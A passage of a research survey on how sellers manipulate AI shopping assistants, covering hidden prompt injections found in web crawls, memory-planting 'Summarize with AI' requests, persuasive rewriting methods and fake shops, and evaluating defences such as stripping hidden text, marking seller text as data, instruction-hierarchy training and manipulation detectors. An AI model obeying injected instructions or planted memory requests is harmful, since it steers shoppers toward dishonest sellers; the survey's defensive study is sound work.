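| C-SEO | 2.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| E-GEO | 5.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 41.0 |
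| AgenticGEO | 3.8 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Statistics Addition | 10.0 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Statistics Addition comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, C-SEO from Puerto and colleagues, and E-GEO from Bagga and colleagues. AgenticGEO uses a model trained to predict which text an AI system will favour. CORE adds text to a product description, checks the product's rank, and keeps revising the text to raise it.

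All five kinds of rewriting ranked higher on average than the original on the three live assistants. CORE averaged about second place out of six, and the original fifth or sixth. Claude, by contrast, ranked the original first on average and CORE last. A seller who used CORE would therefore have done well with the three assistants but badly with a shopping agent built on this Claude model.

The gains are much larger than the roughly half a place that truthful rewriting gained among ten Amazon listings. In LIVE-GEO, all six candidates are the same product, so an assistant can distinguish them by almost nothing except their wording. Real toasters also differ in price, features and ratings, so wording has less influence on the choice.

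CORE's lead over the other methods is also less impressive than it looks. Three of LIVE-GEO's six authors helped develop CORE. LIVE-GEO also gave CORE, but not the other methods, extra rounds of revision based on ChatGPT's rankings of the published pages. But CORE won by wide margins on Grok and Gemini too, so tuning to ChatGPT can't fully explain its lead.

The methods also rewrote each product's seven customer reviews, which an honest seller could not do. An automatic check for unsupported numbers flagged only one of CORE's 80 descriptions, but it did not cover the reviews or claims without numbers. CORE's success is therefore not evidence that truthful rewriting alone would do as well.

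The study also cannot isolate the effect of the live web, because no model ranked both the live pages and the plain text. The researchers tested ChatGPT on GPT-6 with live pages and the older GPT-4o with text. Claude's opposite verdict is probably due more to Claude itself than to how it received the text.

### Disagreement between assistants

Any two of the three live assistants chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands. Most of this agreement comes from CORE's popularity with all three. If each assistant had chosen independently at the rates in the table, pairs would have agreed on 47% to 53% of brands. Grok and Gemini agreed on 48.8%, barely above the 47% expected by chance. A seller who sees a CORE listing win on Grok therefore learns very little about whether that listing will win on Gemini.

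The order of the page addresses in the request also mattered. On ChatGPT, CORE won for 73.8% of brands when its page was last in the list and 93.8% when it was first. Gemini's results are harder to explain. With equal prices and a random order, CORE won for 82.5% of brands, but it won for only 23.8% when its page was always last and 28.8% when it was always first.

Position alone probably does not explain that drop. A random order puts CORE at one end of the list about a third of the time. Even if it won 26% of those cases and all of the others, its total would be about 75%, below 82.5%. Something else may have changed between the runs, such as the model behind Gemini. Kong and colleagues repeated an identical test only on ChatGPT, where the two runs had the same winner for 80% of brands.

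### Getting found

In the main test, the researchers gave each assistant the six page addresses and told it to use only those pages, so LIVE-GEO did not test whether an assistant would find a product by itself. In a variation, the assistant received only the address of the brand's page and had to open the products from there, though it still did not have to find the brand. CORE's share of wins fell from 76.3% to 46.3% on ChatGPT in this variation but rose slightly on Grok, from 67.5% to 71.3%.

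Martinez splits the chance that an assistant cites a page into three parts:

*P*(cited) = *P*(searches the web) × *P*(finds the page, if it searches) × *P*(cites the page, if it finds it)

In one audit in the survey, ChatGPT skipped the web search in 57.8% of repetitions, so it searched in about 42%. The audit used a small set of Swiss queries, so the figure may be quite different for shopping. Suppose a search finds Marlow's toaster page 5% of the time, and ChatGPT then cites it 30% of the time. Marlow would appear in about 0.6% of answers. If a rewrite of the page doubled the citation rate to 60%, Marlow would appear in about 1.3%. But if the same rewrite also reduced the share of searches that found the page to 2%, Marlow would appear in only 0.5%.

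SAGEO Arena is a test system that includes its own search stage. Across 171,003 documents, rewriting only the main text reduced pages' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and in the top ten after re-ranking by 16%. Final citations fell by 6%. An experiment that gave the pages directly to the model would not have detected the first two losses.

New sellers have the most trouble at the search stage. In another study that Martinez reviews, Sharma asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about products from 112 startups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about that type of product. Perplexity recognised 94.3% and mentioned them in 8.3% of general answers. LIVE-GEO's invented brands skipped the search stage, where most of these startups dropped out.

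Martinez reviewed 45 studies, nearly all published between November 2023 and July 2026, and found no technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find a page or on what users do afterwards. LIVE-GEO came out later but does not change this conclusion, because it gave the assistants the page addresses and did not measure purchases.

It would also be hard to detect whether rewriting a page affects its chance of being found. In one audit, the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews on two dates two months apart overlapped by only 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. A seller who rewrites a page and checks again two months later will probably see different sources whether or not the rewrite had any effect.

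### Instructions hidden in web pages

Some site owners already try to instruct AI systems through their pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of them variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions. After reviewing 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

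Their full collection contains 15,387 instructions, including 3,312 that the researchers found by searching for the same phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines. Those extra cases help describe what people write, but only the Common Crawl figure is evidence of how common such instructions are.

Most of the instructions had nothing to do with selling. More than half, 8,894, were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text, or to get bots to reveal themselves. Only 1,521, about a tenth, were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or website. The table divides these by aim, and one instruction can have several aims.

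| Aim of the instruction | Number found | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 35 |
| Make the AI cite the page | 542 | 2 |
| Force a positive review | 502 | 85 |
| Insert links to a site | 346 | 10 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 23 |

The 1,040 promotional instructions came from only 35 hosts, so at most a few dozen site operators were behind them, unless the hosts carried text from many independent sellers. One host had 541 copies of a single instruction that presents its page as the only trustworthy authority on the subject.

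About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. Many were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code, and others were in tiny or pale text.

#### How often models obeyed

The same researchers chose 100 of these instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

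Models obeyed most often when they received only the page's plain text, doing so 3.9% of the time overall and 8% of the time for the smallest models. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate across all models was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Structure can help a model detect a passage hidden from the page's readers, which looks like any other text once the structure is removed.

Longer formats also caused more failures. When given a page's full code, models returned no usable answer in 20.3% of trials, which lowers the instructions' apparent success rate. Excluding those trials raises the rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The failures could explain more of the gap if they occurred mainly in the models most likely to follow the instructions.

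These rates are a poor estimate of what a seller could achieve. The 100 instructions came from the whole collection, where pranks and attempts at disruption outnumbered promotion, and summarizing is a different task from choosing a product. A single average also doesn't show how much models differ. In the E-GEO tests, disguised commands helped products with some models and hurt them with others.

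Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software first searched for typical phrases, Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each match, and people checked the results. The scan found businesses telling AI assistants to promote them over competitors. One instruction was so elaborate that Google thought an automated SEO tool had probably generated it.

Google did not say how many of these promotional instructions it found. It reported that detections in its "malicious" category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That category covers attempts to steal data or damage computers, and Google counted SEO separately, so the increase isn't evidence that sellers were using more promotional instructions.

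### What phrase searches miss

Searching for known phrases detects only manipulation that uses those phrases. Of the four hypothetical Marlow listings, such a search would not flag the truthful rewrite, the vague praise or the false ten-year warranty, and it would flag the hidden instruction only if the seller had used one of the known phrases.

The false warranty is the most serious omission because it is worded just like an honest seller's. A paid review article is just as hard to find because nothing on the page shows the payment.

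The choice of search phrases also affects what researchers conclude about the instructions they find. Khodayari and colleagues report that in 99% of their cases, the instruction was meant to replace the model's task. Many of their search phrases were wording of that kind, so the figure partly reflects their search method. They describe their count as a lower bound because it can miss instructions in other languages, unfamiliar wording and text inside images. A site can also use cloaking to show an instruction only to AI visitors.

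Phrase searches also match many harmless pages, such as tutorials and security articles that quote the same phrases, so both teams had people check the results. About 57% of the Common Crawl matches turned out not to be injected instructions.

A rate of eight pages per million may also be a poor guide to product listings. Most web pages have no particular AI reader whose decision could earn the author money. Job applications do, and the résumé study by Mohan Zhang and co-authors implies that up to about 1,000 résumés per million contain hidden commands. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but sellers who know an agent will read their listings are in a similar position to job applicants.

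### Recommendations planted outside the listing

A seller can also try to influence an assistant before the shopper asks about a product. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that did this through the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

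Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies while examining links in email traffic over 60 days. All 31 were legitimate businesses, in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Some requests went beyond claiming trustworthiness and tried to store a whole sales pitch in the assistant's memory.

Even a model that ignores commands in listings may obey one of these requests, because the request looks like something the shopper typed. The request also doesn't have to include a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, so a search for such phrases would miss it.

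The 50 requests are evidence of attempted manipulation. Microsoft says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. It does not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many recommendations changed. Its examples concern whole companies and their websites, not individual product listings.

#### Planted lists and invented companies

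Some sellers may instead want their product on a page that looks independent, such as a list of the year's best toasters. An assistant that searches the web may treat the list as a reviewer's opinion even if the seller wrote it or paid for it. Martinez cites research suggesting that AI assistants draw heavily on third-party coverage. The research was observational and had industry support. It does not prove that adding such coverage makes an assistant recommend a product, but it explains why sellers might think the coverage is worth buying.

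The promotion network in *GEOHunter* is the best evidence that such buying happens on a large scale. The number of placements doesn't show how many an assistant read or how many purchases followed.

Tests with made-up claims and companies show that AI assistants can repeat false information. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist easily got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a claim he had invented. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the next shopper will see.

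Planting information about an invented company is probably easier than promoting the Marlow as the best toaster on the market with a planted article. Nobody else has written about the company, while the article about the Marlow would have to compete with genuine reviews and professional tests.

Assistants also make mistakes when nobody has planted false information. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, from the SEO company Ahrefs, asked assistants about an imaginary brand called Xarumei, including questions about a defective product and a Black Friday sales spike that never existed. ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40%, partly because it confused Xarumei with Xiaomi and described the brand as a smartphone maker. An experiment on planted pages therefore needs to measure how often an assistant gets things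 wrong without them.

### The trade in GEO services

Microsoft traced the memory requests to free, ready-made software whose makers promoted it as a "growth hack" for language models. A website owner could start using the technique by installing a plugin. Such tools bring the cost of an attempt close to zero, which is when manipulation is most easily profitable in Hu's model.

A cheap tool can spread widely even if it rarely works, because its users have trouble measuring the results. Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied the visitor logs of a website that had rewritten some of its pages for AI assistants. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold overall, but those to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing.

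After accounting for that growth, they estimated that the rewriting multiplied visits by 1.82, with a plausible range of 1.31 to 2.54. They then tested how often their method would produce such a result if they pretended the rewriting had happened at other times. The resulting *p*-value was 0.16, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05. Martinez calls the effect suggestive but not established.

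A GEO agency could accurately tell a client that visits from ChatGPT rose nearly sixfold after it started work. Without the unchanged pages for comparison, the client could easily credit the agency for an increase that came from ChatGPT's own growth. Because an assistant's answers change so much from day to day, most clients would also struggle to tell a lucky week from a lasting improvement.

One industry study in the survey reports that traffic rose 20% compared with a control group after a company used AI agents to optimize its pages on a large scale. Martinez considers this rare evidence from a working business, but the study omits important details, including the group sizes and how the company assigned pages to each group. The extra visitors may also buy nothing, so higher traffic may not mean higher profit. Martinez concludes that claims about the return on GEO spending go well beyond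 the academic evidence.

The agencies and software makers that publish GEO results have something to sell, and so do Fractl and Ahrefs. A finding that assistants are easy to influence can frighten a brand into hiring a consultant or encourage it to try the technique. Firms have less reason to publish an experiment in which the assistant ignored their text, though this doesn't make the published results wrong.

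### Fake shops in assistants' answers

The most direct evidence of harm to shoppers concerns fake shops. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands, collecting 6,795 answers. Podqi looked for shops that impersonated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knockoffs.

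Landymore reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of these answers, 57% recommended the shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. If Podqi asked each assistant the same number of questions, about 5% of all the answers recommended a risky shop.

Podqi asked about things such as a brand's regional websites, and those questions were especially likely to bring up fake shops. Smaller brands were also affected more often. Finding a quiet toaster under $70 is a different task from finding the German website of a little-known shoe brand, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that 5% of shopping requests lead to a fake shop.

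Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure from Podqi, more than 18% of answers, but this covers "fraudulent or invalid" websites. Much of the difference may come from addresses that no longer work, which would waste a shopper's time but not take any money. The same article reports that the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands. Spokeo's co-founder Harrison Tang told CBS News that AI has made it much easier to build a website.

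One of the fakes used the name of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that had closed. The company went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. It no longer had an official website, but people kept looking for its products. According to Futurism, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent sites when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags.

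These shops may not have written anything for AI assistants. A scammer can copy a genuine retailer's photographs and descriptions, so that the details about the handbag are all accurate and only the seller's identity is false. An assistant that compares the description with the maker's specifications would find nothing wrong. It would have to check the shop's identity to detect the fraud.

Recommendations of fake shops are therefore good evidence that assistants can recommend dishonest sellers, but weak evidence that wording aimed at AI caused the recommendations. A scammer might have used conventional SEO to get the site into the search results that the assistant read. Podqi's results, as reported, don't separate the effects of AI-targeted wording from those of conventional SEO.

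### Marketplace listings and lost money

There is little published evidence from marketplace listings themselves. Khodayari and colleagues mention listings and job advertisements as examples of text that outsiders place on a website. They found 2,124 injected instructions in text of this kind, on 25 hosts, but do not say how many were in product listings. Shopping was among the website categories with higher rates of injection even on some popular sites, though the shops' own operators could have written some of those instructions.

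Common Crawl also omits much of what shopping agents read. It excludes pages behind a login, sites that disallow crawling, and merchants' product feeds, so these scans would miss a false claim or hidden instruction in a feed.

Amazon and OpenAI are in a much better position to measure manipulation than outside researchers. They can compare old and new versions of a listing and see whether an agent recommended the product more often after a change. Amazon also knows which customers bought the product and which returned it. An outside researcher could buy a random sample of products and check them against their listings, but would not know which of them an agent had recommended, or why.

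It is impossible to say how much money shoppers have lost, because none of these studies followed a shopper from the manipulated text to the payment. Podqi counted answers, and the scans of Common Crawl counted pages. Losses would also depend on the kind of manipulation. A buyer who pays a fake shop may lose the full price, while one who buys an overpromoted toaster loses only the difference in value between it and a better choice.

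Researchers could place test orders at the shops that assistants recommend, as Wang and colleagues did at counterfeiters' shops, and use the order numbers to estimate an upper limit on sales. But they would still need the shops' visitor records to tell which buyers an assistant had sent.

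## Defences that filter, verify or restructure listing content

Hidden instructions are the easiest kind of manipulation to remove, and false claims in ordinary words are the hardest.

### Removing text that shoppers cannot see

About 70% of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places that browsers never display, such as code comments, data fields for search engines and the headers sent with a page. An agent that read only what a browser shows would avoid most of them, but it would also lose useful information, because honest shops use the data fields for search engines to state prices and availability. Those fields held about a quarter of the instructions found in the body of pages.

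In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured how well such cleaning works. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, inserted instructions in five ways, and had open models answer questions using the pages. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models followed the instructions.

| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Hidden markup removed | Odd characters removed | All defences |
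|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Invisible characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

The last column also includes a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage. Removing hidden markup added about 3% to the typical response time, and the two kinds of cleaning together lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. In a separate test on real web pages, attackers who adapted their wording raised the success rate against all the defences only from 4.3% to 5.4%. But 49% of the instructions that still worked were commands in ordinary visible text, which this kind of cleaning does not remove.

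*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden text in résumés was mostly keywords, so searching for commands would miss most of it. General-purpose detectors also did poorly, because the hidden text was short and surrounded by long genuine text. The researchers therefore built two detectors that look for differences between the page and its extracted text. One measures font size, colour contrast and how much ink each piece of text leaves on the page, then uses a language model to judge whether any hidden text looks deliberate. The other gives a vision model the page image and the extracted text, and uses it to identify text that is missing from the image.

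For product feeds, which may have no displayed page, the platform can instead restrict what sellers submit. Kong and colleagues did this on the LIVE-GEO website, which rejects uploads containing HTML, scripts, links, images or hidden characters. The platform can also show shoppers the full text that the agent read.

A seller can respond by making the command visible. In tests on synthetic résumés in *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) found that the only commands that escaped detection were visible ones, which a recruiter might notice. Barach calls this a "concealment dilemma". The dilemma is weaker for listings, because a shopper who has delegated the choice to an agent may never read them.

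### Marking seller text as data

Developers can also try to stop the model from treating a listing as instructions. Barach's system places the applicant's text between markers and tells the model that everything between them is data. It first deletes any copies of the markers from the text, so an applicant can't close the block early. With filters alone, 16.7% of the attacks still worked, while none worked with the marked block.

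That perfect score is weak evidence. Barach tested only 104 synthetic documents, and the screener was a simulation that looked for commands only outside the block, so commands inside it could not succeed. Real models are less reliable. Guo and Wei told models not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, but the models still followed 24.9% of them when the text was not cleaned. The tests on real web injections found that preserving a page's structure also makes models less likely to obey injected instructions.

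Training can strengthen the distinction. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritise its provider's instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last any text returned by a tool such as web search. During training, another model repeatedly wrote low-priority messages designed to override higher-priority ones, and a program checked whether GPT-5-Mini resisted them.

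After training, the model's average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so those attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary chat, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

Taken literally, the priority rule lets the model follow a seller's instruction as long as it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. If a shopper asks for any toaster under $70, a listing's command to recommend the $64 Marlow doesn't conflict with that request. The developer of a shopping agent therefore needs to add a high-priority rule that the model must ignore instructions in listings.

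### Detectors of optimized writing

These methods do nothing about false warranties or sales talk, because neither contains instructions. Detectors of optimized writing look for signs that someone wrote a text to make it rank highly.

The test closest to a real shop is in *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. Ordinary facts, such as a single safety certification, are supposed to score low. In practice, the system flags a listing if any device scores at least 0.8 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking.

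The attacks came from CORE, the repeated-revision method that did best on live assistants in LIVE-GEO. On Amazon listings, the system detected 97.5% of attacks that used step-by-step reasoning and all that imitated customer reviews. It also flagged 1.4% of honest listings. These rates are probably close to a best case, because three of the four researchers had helped develop CORE and one small model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text.

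The detector missed most subtle manipulation. It flagged only 2.1% of listings rewritten in an authoritative tone, 2.7% of those with added statistics and 0.8% of those that listed every possible use for the product. The lists of uses still improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches. When attackers cut their sales pitch to the length of an honest description, most of the successful attacks escaped the detector. However, the shortened pitches put the product in the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, compared with 51% for the full text. A seller can therefore evade this detector by shortening the pitch, but loses most of the gain.

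A platform could have a model paraphrase every listing neutrally, or cut each one to 500 characters, without having to judge any seller. Both methods blocked about as many CORE attacks as the detector, but they pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector. Paraphrasing did better against the subtler methods, blocking 35 of 51 otherwise successful rewrites, while the detector blocked 10. However, paraphrasing cannot correct a false warranty claim, because a faithful paraphrase repeats it.

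#### Separating false rewrites from honest ones

A detector that penalizes all optimized text would hurt sellers who only made their facts clearer. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested for this by rewriting the same web page in two ways. One version kept all the facts, while the other added a specific false claim supported by fabricated experts, studies or testimonials. The study covered 247 questions, each with five source pages, and gave the rewritten pages to three open models.

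Without a defence, the attack success rate was 55.7%, counting an answer that hedged the false claim as half a success. Two ready-made safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, lowered it by only 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points, because they screen for harmful content and the false pages contained none. A third product checked each answer against the retrieved text. With Llama 4 Scout, it rejected 98.4% of answers even when nobody had tampered with the pages.

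Zheng and colleagues then built their own detector, which converts each passage into numbers that represent its meaning and style. It blocks passages that closely resemble known examples of eight kinds of false rewriting. The detector lowered the success rate to 29.2% and blocked 2.2% of passages in the honest condition, about the same as the 2.3% it blocked when no page had been rewritten.

The detector blocked only 10.3% of passages in the attacked condition, yet this halved the attack's success. The passage counts suggest that this percentage counts passages from the four untouched pages in the total, so the detector may have blocked a large share of the false passages.

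The detector seems to rely heavily on how the false claims were presented. The original attack had to repeat its claim in at least three places. Against a separately written attack prompt without this requirement, the detector lowered the success rate only from 50.6% to 34.4%. A listing that changes "two-year" to "ten-year" gives the detector even less to recognise. The study did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

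Filters can also make an attack more effective. With Llama 4 Scout, Granite Guardian worsened the outcome for 74 questions and improved it for 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim. A filter on toaster listings could do similar harm by deleting a rival's accurate remark that ten-year warranties are rare.

#### When the target is truthful optimization

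Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, define an attack much more broadly. Their attack pages keep the original facts but count as attacks because someone rewrote them to influence the answer. Each test gave a model ten web pages, including one rewritten with one of seven GEO methods.

Their defence has two parts. A small re-ranker learns to place the original page, and another relevant page, above the rewritten one. To keep its old judgment of ordinary pages, it learns only a correction to an existing re-ranker:

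*r*(page) = log(new ranking probability / old ranking probability)

Training lowers *r* for the rewritten page relative to the two ordinary pages, and penalizes the system for treating the two ordinary pages differently from each other. The answering model then receives the top five pages, along with written guidance on which sources to trust. An AI analyst develops this guidance by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed. The researchers built both parts from 36 examples covering three of the methods, then tested them on 616 cases covering all seven.

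| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page (%) | Use of ordinary pages (% of use with no attack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32 | 87.80 |
| Filter for unnatural text | 50.03 | 87.74 |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 46.98 | 83.31 |
| Re-ranker and guidance | 6.20 | 94.12 |

These are averages over five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The fixed warning helped most with GPT-5.5, but it also made that model use fewer ordinary sources. The full defence had a much larger effect, which held for four rewriting methods not used to build it.

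The low figure of 6.20% is also a problem for shopping agents. Every answer must cite at least one of the ten pages, so an average page appears in at least 10% of answers. The rewritten page therefore did worse than average, although its facts hadn't changed. If a shopping agent used this defence, the Marlow toaster could lose sales because its seller had explained the high-lift lever clearly. Martinez's proposed tests for honest optimization would allow that rewrite, and the detector built by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to those tests.

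### Checking claims against outside records

LIVE-GEO's checker ignores style and compares the numbers in a description with the product's specifications. It flags numbers that the specifications contradict or don't support, but accepts unit conversions and values that can be derived from the specifications. On 194 cases from three general fact-checking datasets, it gave the right answer for 176 (90.7%), missed 13 errors and raised five false alarms. It also agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on all 50 product descriptions they read.

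The checker, which examined only numbers, flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions. Eighty of these came from Statistics Addition, whose prompt allows hypothetical figures such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Moving flagged products to the bottom stopped Statistics Addition from winning, but it also raised the share of first places on ChatGPT that went to CORE, which persuades mainly with words, from 82.5% to 86.3%.

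The specifications in LIVE-GEO were reliable because the researchers invented the products. In a real shop, the seller often fills in the specifications too, so a useful check needs a record that the seller cannot edit.

Tang and colleagues created such a record by running every software tool in their market. They compared each claim with the sample output the seller had seen, to check whether the seller had grounds for it, and with what the tool actually returned, to check whether it was true. Running a data tool 30 times takes little effort, whereas testing how long a toaster lasts takes months and may destroy the toaster.

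The table suggests what outside evidence could add for different claims.

| Claim | Outside evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 watts | A measurement | The seller may later change the product |
| Ten-year warranty | The warranty document | The company may refuse to honour it |
| Design award | The organiser's list of winners | Anyone may be able to buy the award |
| Lasts for years | Durability tests, returns and repairs | A new product has no record yet |
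| Organic | A certificate confirmed by its issuer | The issuer may have inspected poorly |

An "organic" claim is especially difficult to verify. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* classes attributes like this as credence properties, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. The seller holds the only record, so the platform never observes the truth. A laboratory can test flour for banned pesticides, but a clean sample doesn't prove that the farmer grew the wheat organically. Purchase data help little, because customers who can't tell the difference won't return the flour.

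Certification leaves the checking to someone who can visit the farm. The agent still has to confirm the certificate with its issuer, because a seller can easily copy another company's certificate number. If the agent finds no confirmation, it can attribute the claim to the seller and ignore the claim when ranking products. This removes the reward for lying, but it also disadvantages honest small producers who can't afford certification.

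### Making wording matter less

Standard attribute fields leave sellers less room to persuade. If the agent reads a toaster's slot width as a number and its lever type from a fixed list, persuasive wording can't influence it. The fields have to restrict what sellers enter, though, because many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in structured data. Sellers can still enter false values, but these are easier to check than claims scattered through prose. The main drawback is the loss of details like those needed by the buyer whose toaster threw its toast. Reading descriptions for such details is a large part of what makes an AI agent useful.

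Shuffling the candidates stops any seller from keeping a permanent place at the top of the list. It does much less to limit the effect of wording, and CORE still won for most brands on ChatGPT when the order was random. A single shuffle also leaves each shopper's result dependent on an arbitrary order. When Kong and colleagues reversed the order for three models that received the listings as text, each model kept the same winner for only 44% to 73% of brands. Running the comparison in several orders and averaging the results would remove more of this effect.

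Repeated queries reduce random variation in a similar way. Martinez cites a suggestion to repeat each question seven or eight times when measuring how visible a source is, though it is based on a small set of Swiss queries. Repetition can't correct a consistent preference for certain wording, and may strengthen it. Suppose manipulative text makes an agent choose the Marlow over one rival 75% of the time. If the runs are independent, a majority vote across seven runs will choose the Marlow about 93% of the time.

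Voting among several models helps when a trick works on only a few of them. In the E-GEO tests, disguised commands raised products' rankings with two models and lowered them with three, so a majority vote would usually have gone against those products. But CORE worked on all three live assistants. If the assistants chose independently at the rates measured in LIVE-GEO, at least two of them would have picked CORE for about 79% of brands, more than any one did alone. Adding models that rank differently, such as the Claude model that ranked CORE last, would help more than adding models that share a weakness. Each extra model also adds to the cost of every purchase.

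### False alarms and the lies that remain

An error rate that looks small in a study can affect many honest sellers in a large marketplace. Suppose a marketplace has a million listings and 1% of them use text like CORE's. At the rates Yu and colleagues measured on Amazon products, their detector would flag about 9,900 of these and 13,900 honest listings, so nearly 60% of the flagged listings would be honest. If only one listing in a thousand were manipulative, 93% of the flagged listings would be honest.

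A toaster maker that sells 100 units a month through agents, at a profit of $8 each, could lose up to $800 a month if a detector wrongly sends its listing to the bottom of the ranking, until someone corrects the mistake. Yu and colleagues record which persuasive device triggered each flag, so that a seller can contest a specific finding. A gentler response is to ignore the suspect sentence and judge the rest of the listing, so an innocent seller loses only the benefit of that sentence. Penalising a seller's account needs stronger evidence than a detector's flag.

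Honest sellers also find it hard to avoid false alarms because they may not know the detector exists. A dishonest seller can keep submitting new versions until one gets through. Limiting how often sellers can edit their listings would slow this down but would also delay honest corrections.

These trials lead dishonest sellers towards plausible lies. Suppose 900 of 1,000 dishonest listings use crude hype and the other 100 plainly state a false warranty. A filter that catches 95% of the hype and none of the false warranties stops 855 listings, a detection rate of 85.5%. If the sellers behind those 855 listings all switch to plain false warranties, the same filter catches almost none of the 1,000 listings. A platform can measure its defences more realistically by regularly planting plain, false claims in test listings and counting how many its agent repeats to a simulated shopper.

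## Penalties and ranking rules that change what sellers earn

Filters miss plainly worded false claims, but some buyers discover them after the product arrives and complain. A platform can use complaints, returns, deposits and its control over payouts to make lying less profitable without judging every claim.

### A penalty based on complaints

Complaints mix real harm with error. Some misled buyers complain, others don't bother, and a few satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A penalty proportional to all complaints therefore hurts honest sellers too. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a rule that ignores complaints up to a noise floor and lowers the seller's rating for the excess:

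*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

- *P* is the fall in the seller's rating, on a scale where five stars equal 1.
- *c* is the overall severity, which the platform chooses.
- *r* is the seller's current rating, so 4.5 stars is 0.9.
- λ sets how much harder the rule hits well-rated sellers.
- *D* is the share of buyers who complain.
- τ is the noise floor, the complaint rate that the platform forgives.

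The simulation used a λ of about 3.6 and a τ of about 7.5%. As an example, suppose two sellers each have 4.5 stars and *c* is 1 (an invented value). The honest seller gets mistaken complaints from 5% of buyers, which is below τ, so it has no penalty. The dishonest seller misleads two-thirds of its buyers. If 20% of those buyers complain, along with 5% of the rest, *D* is 15%. The penalty is then (1 + 3.6 × 0.9) × 0.075 = 0.318, or 1.6 stars. A two-star seller with the same complaint rate would lose only 0.9 stars. Ratings recover slowly in rounds with few complaints, and sellers with lower ratings sell less.

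The rule is harsher on well-rated sellers because the study assumes buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. A λ of 3.6 means misled customers of the worst-rated seller complain 4.6 times as often as those of the best-rated one. The platform can't measure this ratio from complaints because it never learns which buyers were misled. It can estimate the noise floor from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

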